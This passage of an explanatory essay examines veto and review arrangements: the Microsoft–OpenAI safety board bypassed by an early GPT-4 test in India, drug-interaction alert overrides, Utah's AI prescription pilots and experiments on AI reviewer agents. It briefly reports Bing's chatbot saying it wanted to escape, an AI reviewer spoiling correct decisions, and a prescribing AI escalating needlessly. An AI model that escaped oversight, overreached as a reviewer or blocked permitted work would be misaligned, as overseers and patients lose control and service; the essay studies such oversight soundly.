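Microsoft (2023) described the joint Deployment Safety Board in a statement of its AI safety policies for the UK AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required such a review. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means use in a product such as Bing.

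For each review, the companies' staff prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The evidence could include evaluations by outsiders and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft alone then reviewed the finished product, because filters and usage limits added at that stage can change the risk. A new OpenAI model in Bing should therefore have passed both reviews.

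Microsoft named GPT-4, the model used in the India test, as one that the board had reviewed. Its description of the board does not mention the test or explain what the thresholds were, who sat on the board, how the members voted or whether either company could block a release alone. Without that last detail, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI had a full veto or only a say in a joint discussion.

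### The test and the denial

Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it first tested chatbots in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". OpenAI shared the model that became GPT-4 with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft tested a version of it in Bing in India later that year. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 about the chatbot's hostile replies. GPT-4 may not have produced those replies, since Microsoft had used other models in its Indian tests. Semafor reported that Microsoft had apparently missed some of the complaints.

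Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur and OpenAI director, heard about the test by chance. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described how in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which the New Yorker published in April 2026; Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

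The public learned of the test in June 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned that April. In a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished, he said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. He added that the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

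The denial worked for a while. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. Readers had to choose between a former employee's second-hand account and a large company's firm statement, with no record that both sides accepted.

Microsoft later confirmed the test it had denied. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) dates the confirmation to after the New Yorker article, but it must have come much earlier, because on 8 August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman about "Microsoft's admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval. They cited the same New York Times report from June, so the newspaper had probably updated it. The NZ Herald's copy still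 contains only the denial. Microsoft therefore confirmed the test within about two months of denying it, but more than a year and a half after running it.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Her sworn testimony matches Microsoft's own admission, so it is no longer in serious doubt that the deployment came before the board's evaluation.

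### Who at OpenAI knew

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. Madhyamam Online's summary of the New Yorker investigation says that OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if the leaders heard about the plan but not that Microsoft had carried it out. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, blames Altman for failing to tell the directors. This criticism and the New Yorker's wording both imply that Altman knew, but neither shows when he found out. The safest conclusion is that some employees knew before the directors did, and that McCauley heard about the test from one of them rather than from Altman.

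If OpenAI did advise against the test, the advice was a flag and Microsoft overrode it. A similar dispute followed over the public launch of the new Bing in early 2023. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly because the chatbot's inaccurate and strange replies might take time to reduce, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023). Microsoft launched anyway, and within weeks the chatbot told a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. The warning about strange replies was correct, though the replies were embarrassing rather than catastrophic.

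OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had decided. By Hagey's account, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later discovered that it had approved only one. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in a recorded deposition for the court case that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review. If these accounts are right, the directors and senior managers depended on the chief executive for information that the safety board could have sent them directly.

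### How serious the bypass was

Campbell testified that the model tested in India posed no huge risk itself, but that the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of xAI, the company Musk founded.

The low risk only partly weakens the case against Microsoft. If a partner may skip the review whenever it considers a model safe, the review can no longer catch the models that partner wrongly considers safe. In the earlier two-party example, the share of harmful actions that pass would rise from 1% back to 10%, even if the partner asked for a second opinion whenever it had doubts. Campbell's argument about precedents is strong because nobody can know in advance which low-risk judgement will be wrong.

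Microsoft may also have believed that a limited test was not a release. Its 2023 statement lists gradual release among the ways it reduced risk in Bing, since problems can surface, and do less damage, before most users have access. A review that took months would make such tests less useful. But the users in India were customers who did not know they were trying GPT-4, and "downstream deployment" is broad enough to include them. Companies can avoid this dispute by requiring review before anyone outside the two companies uses the model, perhaps with a quicker review for small tests.

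Shaw gave another defence in 2024, saying that a "predecessor" of the safety board had reviewed and approved the GPT-4 technology released in early 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes began in 2021. The companies may have reorganised the board in between. Either way, an approval in early 2023 could not have authorised a test in 2022.

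The episode played some part in the conflict that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, before he returned a few days later. OpenAI disputes that safety concerns caused the dismissal. The directors' stated complaint was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Hagey lists the India test alongside Altman's personal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which was unrelated to AI safety. The test is therefore better evidence that information did not reach the directors than that they dismissed Altman over a dangerous model.

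The trial concerned Musk's accusation that OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury heard Campbell on the same day as a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance, the Piedmont Exedra reported. The India test was evidence of how OpenAI treated its commitments. The trial was not about the board's rules or whether Microsoft had broken an agreement by running the test.

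### A veto on paper

Microsoft deployed the model without the safety board's consent, so it was technically able to do so. Outsiders do not know exactly what access Microsoft had, but it was evidently enough to release its own version to users. A forum post on the *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* noted that the Bing chatbot did not use the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to behave well, and asked why the companies were not more open about Microsoft's access. The board's approval was a veto on paper, which depends on the other party's willingness to wait. A veto is *technically enforced* if the action cannot happen until the approval arrives.

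The companies could have enforced the approval requirement in several ways. OpenAI could have kept the model and answered Bing's requests itself, as it does for customers who pay to use its models over the internet, and refused requests from any product the board had not cleared. Microsoft could instead have received an encrypted copy that would run only with a key from OpenAI. Or the software that releases new versions of Bing could have required a digital signature from each company.

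Each method is vulnerable if one partner controls the computers. OpenAI develops its models on Microsoft's cloud infrastructure, so Microsoft's administrators might be able to remove a check that runs there. A signature requirement would still stop a product team that had forgotten the review or hoped nobody would notice. Bypassing it would take a deliberate act by more people, which would be harder to explain as a misunderstanding. To stop a determined partner, OpenAI would have to keep the model, or the key to it, somewhere Microsoft could not reach.

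Even within a single company, a rule without technical enforcement can fail. In April 2024, Microsoft withdrew a language model called WizardLM-2 because its researchers in Beijing had published it without a required safety check, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Withdrawing a published model does not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

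### No known duty to report, and no known penalty

Microsoft's public description of the safety board does not mention a duty to report a bypass. If a private agreement included one, it did not work well, because the board learned of the test from complaints about Bing. A test without visible problems might have remained secret much longer. Late notice was a problem again in 2026, when outside organisations waited months to hear about some incidents involving AI agents.

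Employees who knew about the test had few safe ways to report it. In a June 2024 statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Hilton argued that an employee who sees their AI company break a safety commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself". Strict confidentiality agreements prevented employees from going public. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline only in March 2024, more than a year after the India test.

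Hilton, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies asked for protection for staff who reveal confidential information about risks after internal channels have failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that such disclosures can be dangerous and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. His objection has some merit when the disclosure is public, but it does not apply to a rule requiring Microsoft to tell OpenAI's directors when it deploys an OpenAI model without approval, because both companies already know the confidential details.

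Kokotajlo's account also suggests that the bypass had no consequences, since the safety board let the wider release proceed. No penalty has become public. The penalty needed to deter a bypass depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that skipping a review lets a company launch early and earn an extra $10 million. If its partner has a 50% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $20 million to make the bypass unprofitable on average. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed $100 million. An automatic message to both companies whenever a new model starts serving users would raise the chance of discovery close to 100%, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. The message would also reach both companies when the person responsible for reporting the launch didn't want to report it.

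Some critics concluded that the companies could not police themselves. An article on Toner's criticism of Altman quoted a call for a regulator with the expertise and authority to oversee AI companies (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft had supported government licences for highly capable models in its 2023 statement. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI whether its planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, would let the institute delay or stop a release. A regulator with that power could act even when both companies wanted to go ahead, which a veto between them cannot do.

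### What has become of the board

Warren and Trahan also asked OpenAI for the details missing from Microsoft's description: the capability threshold, the board's decision process, who could veto a product and when somebody could overrule the veto. They wanted a list of every time a product had bypassed the safety rules. By then it was no longer clear which company the board belonged to. OpenAI had told the public that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve models above a certain capability threshold, while the report on WizardLM-2 described a board of the same name as Microsoft's own.

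Since then, each company has described safety procedures of its own. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) includes a risk-based deployment decision and its own channels for oversight and reporting. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the development and release of models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in September that this committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. It is unclear whether the joint board still meets, or whether either company can still stop the other from deploying a model they share.

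## Prescriptions, where safety warnings are overridden and pharmacies can refuse

Microsoft could run its Bing test without the safety board because it already had the model. With a prescription, the pharmacy usually has the tablets rather than the doctor, and the patient gets nothing until a pharmacist hands them over, so the pharmacy's veto is technically enforced. Most of the software in this chain is older and works from tables of known dangers, but in Utah, AI systems have also begun to issue prescriptions.

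### From the warning to the pharmacy counter

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The doctor's software checks the new drug against the patient's record and warns that the combination can cause bleeding. The doctor can cancel the order, or override the warning and send the prescription to a pharmacy. The pharmacy's software then checks the prescription against its own record of what the patient has collected, which may include drugs prescribed by other doctors. The pharmacist can fill the prescription, phone the doctor or refuse.

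In the United States, the patient's insurer often runs a third check when the pharmacy asks for payment. MedImpact's *NCPDP DUR Reference Guide*, for pharmacies that send claims to the company, describes several levels of response. A pharmacy cannot override a hard rejection and usually needs prior authorisation from the insurer. It can override a soft rejection by submitting codes, and it can ignore an informational message. For soft rejections, Medi-Cal Rx's *NCPDP Reject Code 88 DUR Reference Guide* (2022) tells pharmacists to use their professional judgement. Even a hard rejection blocks only the insurer's payment, so a patient could in principle pay for the drug without insurance.

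The chain is therefore close to joint approval, except that the first check cannot stop anything unless the doctor agrees with it.

### Careless doctors or poor warnings

Doctors override most of the warnings they see. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research because frequent overrides had raised doubts about whether the software was useful. Rates vary widely between studies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that prescribers in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 60% of 24,849 drug interaction warnings between 2009 and 2011. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports an override rate of 88.2% for 38,409 "very severe" warnings at another large teaching hospital. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in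 *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a rate of 92.2% at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia.

A high override rate alone is little evidence of how well doctors judge warnings. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and that the software flags nine of them along with 99 harmless ones. A doctor with perfect judgement would override the 99 harmless warnings, or 92% of the total. A doctor who overrode 92% of the warnings at random would let through about eight of the nine dangerous prescriptions.

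Researchers can tell these doctors apart by asking experts to judge individual overrides. In the Harvard practices, researchers randomly chose eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers considered 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, which probably made overriding the rest harder to justify. Prescribers who override less often may have a lower share of unjustified overrides.

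Another method is to check whether pharmacists who review an override would change anything. At the hospital with the "very severe" warnings, pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. This points to poor warnings much more than to careless prescribers. The software looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about the patient, such as heart measurements. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the warnings, so correcting one rule might remove almost half of them.

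The 3.2% is far below the 31.8% that the Harvard reviewers considered inappropriate, but the two figures measure different things. A pharmacist may disagree with an override and still not think it worth a recommendation. Hospital staff can also watch a patient on a risky drug combination more closely than a family doctor can, which makes more overrides reasonable.

In Medina, the reasons doctors gave most often for overriding a warning were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of the overrides, doctors said they would follow the software's advice, but the statistics still count the warning as overridden. Doctors may pick a reason from the menu only because it is the quickest way to close the window, so researchers also need to check whether the blood test or dose change took place.

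Frequent false warnings can lead people to dismiss true ones too. This effect, called *alert fatigue*, may also affect software users who have to approve an AI agent's actions one after another. Where it occurs, the remedy is to remove poor warnings before adding stronger ones, but evidence on which warnings help patients is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 13 randomised trials and 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after a change. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal influences, so an apparent benefit could have another cause.

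### The price of a near hard stop

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much stronger warning in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either a near hard stop or usual practice. The warning concerned combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. They counted a warning as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

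The near hard stop succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early, after about six months, because the new warning had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others, all of whom needed treatment immediately.

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 warnings would have succeeded. The near hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders, or roughly 21 for each known delay. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how many of those orders would have hurt somebody and how harmful the delays were. If one in 50 had led to serious bleeding, the veto would have prevented fewer than two cases of bleeding and delayed treatment for four patients. The trial shows that false blocks can injure patients too, so the earlier comparison of harms prevented with harmless actions blocked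 should give each false block more weight when the action is an urgent treatment.

A weaker barrier might avoid some of these delays. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined one at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where physicians needed a password to override warnings about drug interactions. A password makes a careless click less likely but leaves the decision with the physician, who can still treat an emergency at once. Because it adds no second opinion, it does little to stop a physician who is confident and wrong. To catch those mistakes, the hospital needs a colleague or pharmacist who can release the order within minutes at any hour.

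### Whether the pharmacy learns of the override

In the warfarin example, the pharmacist would benefit from knowing that the doctor's software recorded a flag and that the doctor overrode it. American prescribers and pharmacies exchange electronic prescriptions in a format called SCRIPT, maintained by the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs (NCPDP). An older version, SCRIPT 10.6, divides a new prescription into segments for such things as the prescriber, the patient and the drug, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

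SCRIPT also has fields for drug-use evaluation, which can carry codes for the danger detected, the professional's response and the result, as well as the other drug involved and a reason for going ahead. When a prescriber's software fills them in, the prescription also serves as the override notice. It arrives before the patient has taken anything, which is much better timing than that of the advice message in card payments.

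But the fields are optional, and there seems to be no published count of how often prescribers' software fills them in. The reason may never leave the doctor's system. For example, Ensora Health's *Select Drug Review Override Reason* (2025), a help page for prescribing software, explains how to pick a reason such as "Benefits outweigh risks" before sending the prescription, but does not mention whether the pharmacy receives the reason.

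Without the reason, the pharmacist cannot tell whether the doctor considered the danger or never saw a warning. A cautious pharmacist will phone with a question the doctor may already have answered. A busy one may assume the doctor knew about the danger, while the doctor relied on the pharmacy to catch any mistake, so each check is weaker because the other exists. Pharmacists also override their own software's warnings, as *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* documents for nine outpatient pharmacies in one health system.

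To override an insurer's soft rejection, a pharmacist must submit codes, or the insurer will not pay. Pharmacies could similarly return any prescription that has a severe interaction but no reason for overriding the warning. Doctors would then give a reason, though perhaps just the first one on the menu. A reason like "benefits outweigh risks" fits almost any prescription. With a more specific one, such as "will check clotting on Thursday", the pharmacist knows what the doctor plans to do and somebody can check later whether it happened.

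### An AI that renews prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began testing an AI from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state can suspend particular rules for a company while it collects data, and it agreed not to enforce licensing rules against the AI's renewals. The test covers about 190 drugs, including blood pressure medicines and antidepressants but no controlled substances.

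Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing prescriptions with an AI. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The AI looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database, and passes the case to a physician if it finds one. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. If the renewal seems appropriate, it goes to the patient's pharmacy. Cases outside the guidelines go to a physician.

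Under the agreement, physicians review each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review each renewal afterwards, and after that they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. If that is right, the AI will get much less scrutiny than agreed when it first starts to act alone.

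Under the agreement, every renewal from the AI must carry a label that identifies it as such, and a pharmacist with doubts can escalate it to a Doctronic physician. The state's waivers cover Doctronic and its clinicians, not pharmacists, so a pharmacist can still refuse to fill a renewal that looks unsafe. The label does not show which dangers the AI considered. Doctronic must log each of the AI's decision points for review, but the agreement does not describe a way for a pharmacist to read the log at the counter.

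The physician who answers the pharmacist's questions works with the company whose AI approved the renewal. That physician may be quick and well informed but is less independent than the patient's own doctor. The pharmacist's physical control of the medicine partly makes up for this, since the pharmacist does not have to dispense it if the answer is unconvincing.

From the second phase, Doctronic must also report how often pharmacists escalate. A low rate could mean that the renewals are sound or that pharmacists are too busy to object. Reviewing a sample of the renewals that pharmacists filled without comment would help show which is true, as expert review does for overridden warnings.

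### What the early results measure

A state spokesperson told Axios that, before the pilot, Doctronic's data showed its AI matched human doctors' prescription recommendations in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Agreement was lower in the pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the physicians reviewing those cases agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

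The 97% figure includes every renewal that at least one physician approved. A second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The 91% figure is therefore more cautious, though a request for more information is a milder response than calling a renewal unsafe. A fairer test would also send some accepted renewals to a second physician, without revealing the first one's opinion.

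The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and called 31% overly cautious. That is about nine unnecessary escalations per 100 requests, compared with six or seven renewals that the first physician questioned. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would probably reduce unnecessary escalations but increase false approvals, so the company should measure both again after any change.

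Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgements, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The officials had also removed one drug from the list.

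About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone, because a practitioner still authorised every renewal at that stage. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It relies on hard stops to keep the system from dispensing controlled substances. A hard stop makes sense here because the AI has no legitimate reason to renew those drugs and a false block is almost impossible. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, although some pharmacists found the service convenient.

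### The medical board's flag

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that each renewal needs a new clinical judgement, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that physicians were approving every renewal in the first phase and that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It described the board's role as advisory and objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, which it said sidestepped the state's open meetings law.

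The board had raised a concern but had no veto, and the state promptly replied with an override notice that gave its reasons. Alan Smith, who heads the board, was not satisfied. Speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he said, "We were essentially told: 'Yes this is going on,'" and added that the board had no say. The state later formed a working group with the board.

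The state's main reason for refusing, that a doctor approves each renewal, will also stop applying once physicians review renewals only after the pharmacy has received them. The board's flag would then deserve a new decision, with a new notice if the state goes ahead again. An override notice is more useful if it names the conditions it depends on, because whoever raised the flag can then tell when to ask again.

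### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further by having an AI issue first prescriptions. Adults in Utah answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments, and it does not treat severe acne or prescribe oral medicines.

Published accounts of the review agree on the numbers of patients but differ on how many physicians take part and how often they review cases. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) follows the company's announcement, in which two physicians must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician checks a 10% sample each month and every case with an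 escalation or side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

| Physician review | Doctronic's agreement | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
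| Afterwards, a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month, or a weekly sample |

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage is a weak test of serious harm. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such case among 100 patients. Physicians will also have removed any bad prescriptions they noticed, so the patients' health will reflect the decisions of both the AI and the physicians. The 95% target is not very demanding either, since Nolla reports that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.

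Sampling in the final stage works best against repeated mistakes. A 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including any one wrong prescription. If the AI makes the same mistake for 20 patients, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 88%. By then most of the 20 will have begun treatment, so the company also needs a way to find and warn the other patients.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla's pilot, leaves in force every law it does not expressly waive. Nolla may share only the patient data pharmacists need to fill a prescription. A pharmacist can therefore refuse a prescription that conflicts with an allergy or another drug on the pharmacy's record. Pharmacists would find it much harder to tell from a prescription that the AI mistook another skin condition for acne, so they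 add little protection against misdiagnosis. The agreement also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service, which gives the company a reason to catch such mistakes itself.

It is unsettled whether federal law allows any of this. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and whether an AI may prescribe at all.

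Utah is meanwhile drafting permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a 24 November 2026 proposal that distinguishes AI that waits for a clinician's decision from AI that acts first. The proposal defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. The physicians in Nolla's first stage could meet this definition if they examine each case properly. The later daily, weekly or monthly reviews could not, because the patient would already have the prescription.

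## Experiments on AI reviewers that can block, replace or only advise

In Utah's pilots, physicians review what an AI prescribes. A company can also use a second AI as the reviewer, which is cheaper and available at any hour, but it must decide how much power to give that reviewer. Researchers have begun to test the options with AI agents built on language models, mostly in simulations where a single team ran every agent. The results therefore show how reviewers behave under different rules, but not how two companies would treat each other's warnings.

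### One reviewer under two rules

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested two rules that give a reviewer different amounts of power over another agent's decision. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation replaces the decision whenever the software can read it. (Ali uses "override" for replacing a decision, not for going ahead despite a flag.) Under the *evidence gate*, the reviewer must first supply a record proving that the decision breaks a binding rule and that the proposed repair obeys it. Ordinary software checks this record against the task's data.

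In one set of tasks, the agent chose among seven portfolios of public projects. It had to find the one with the greatest public benefit among those that stayed within a budget and provided a minimum level of coverage for a protected group. If the first agent picks a portfolio that costs too much, the reviewer satisfies the gate by giving the portfolio's cost, the budget and an alternative that meets both the budget and coverage requirements. If the first agent instead picks a permitted portfolio that is only second best, the gate keeps it, even if the reviewer has found the best one.

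In the other tasks, seven policies and the preferences of seven invented people each had a position in space. The agent had to choose the policy closest to everybody overall that was not too far from one protected person's preferences.

Ali used 96 tasks of each kind and two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. For every task, the model reviewed three decisions: the correct one, one that broke a rule, and one that was permitted but not the best. Ali then applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in outcome comes from the rule, not the reviewer's judgement. The table shows, in percentage points, how using the gate instead of broad override changed how often the final choice was the best one.

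| Tasks and reviewer | First decision correct | First decision broke a rule | First decision permitted but not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

Under broad override, each model spoiled 85 of the 96 correct spatial decisions, while the gate spoiled none. The design guarantees the direction of this effect, because a reviewer cannot prove a violation that does not exist. For the same reason, the gate can never improve a permitted decision. The experiment measures how much each restriction matters. On permitted but inferior portfolios, broad override found the best choice in 49 of 96 cases with Qwen and 84 with Mistral, and the gate prevented all of these improvements. In the spatial tasks, broad override found the best choice only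 twice with Qwen and six times with Mistral.

A similar gate could suit two companies that cannot inspect each other's systems. In the server purchase described earlier, the buyer's monitor could stop the order only by sending a signed copy of the current spending limit, which the seller's software would compare with the price. The seller would not need to know how reliable the monitor usually is. But the gate would block any warning that depends on judgement, such as a suspicion that a supplier may soon go bankrupt.

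### How the mix of decisions settles the choice

Neither rule is always better. Ali calculates the gate's overall advantage as a weighted average:

advantage of the gate = c × D₁ + v × D₂ + u × D₃

Here *c* is the share of first decisions that are correct, *v* the share that break a rule and *u* the share that are permitted but inferior. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the three figures in one row of the table. Suppose 60% of an agent's portfolio decisions are correct, 10% break a rule and 30% are permitted but inferior. With Qwen as the reviewer, the gate's advantage over broad override is 0.6 × 59.4 − 0.1 × 2.1 − 0.3 × 51.0, or about 20 points. With Mistral it is 0.6 × 40.6 − 0.3 × 87.5, or about −2 points, so broad override is slightly better. The first agent is equally good in both cases, but Mistral is much better than Qwen at improving its inferior decisions.

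If no decision breaks a rule, the gate does better once the correct share exceeds the size of D₃ divided by the sum of the sizes of D₁ and D₃. For Qwen on portfolios, this threshold is 51.0 ÷ (59.4 + 51.0), or 46.2%. It is 68.3% for Mistral on portfolios, but only 2.3% and 6.6% for the two models on spatial tasks, where neither reviewer helped much.

Ali also let the models make their own first decisions on the spatial tasks. Qwen got 8 of 96 right and Mistral got 4. Most of their other choices were permitted but not the best. Compared with broad override, the gate raised the share of best choices by 6.3 points for Qwen and lowered it by 2.1 points for Mistral, though the Mistral difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

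The formula counts only best choices, so it treats a missed improvement as being as bad as a broken rule. Most companies would weigh them differently. In a follow-up test, Mistral reviewed 48 permitted but inferior decisions under a form of broad override. It replaced 30 with the best choice and five with a choice that broke a rule, or six improvements for each new violation. If we ignore its other replacements, that power is worth granting only if a violation does less than six times as much harm as an improvement does good.

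### Offered escalation, neither model used it

In the first test of broad override, the reviewer was always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged needless changes. In the follow-up test, Ali therefore let the reviewer keep, replace or escalate the decision, and told it to escalate if it could not verify the comparison. Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews.

Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions, but it also kept all 48 inferior ones and 19 of the 48 that broke a rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions with worse ones, three of which broke a rule. Given the same three options, Qwen intervened too little and Mistral too much, so a company cannot assume that options which work with one model will work with another.

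The result also suggests that escalation should not depend on the reviewer detecting its own uncertainty. If software automatically sends every disagreement to a third party, neither system has to flag uncertainty.

Asking the reviewer to write down more did not reliably help either. When Ali required the reviewer to add the total score of its recommended policy, the number of cases in which Qwen found the best choice fell from 23 to 17 out of 288, while Mistral's rose from 24 to 34. But Mistral's share of permitted outcomes fell from 99.0% to 94.4%, and 38 of its answers no longer had a valid format. Companies that add fields to a flag or an override notice should test whether their agents still fill in the existing fields correctly.

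Both models were far weaker than the best current systems, and Ali compressed them to run on a single Apple computer. Stronger reviewers would probably spoil fewer correct decisions. The tasks also had seven listed options and a known right answer, which real purchases rarely have. A gate is only as good as the rule it checks, so it would fail if the spending limit were outdated.

### A strict decision agent still needs a flag

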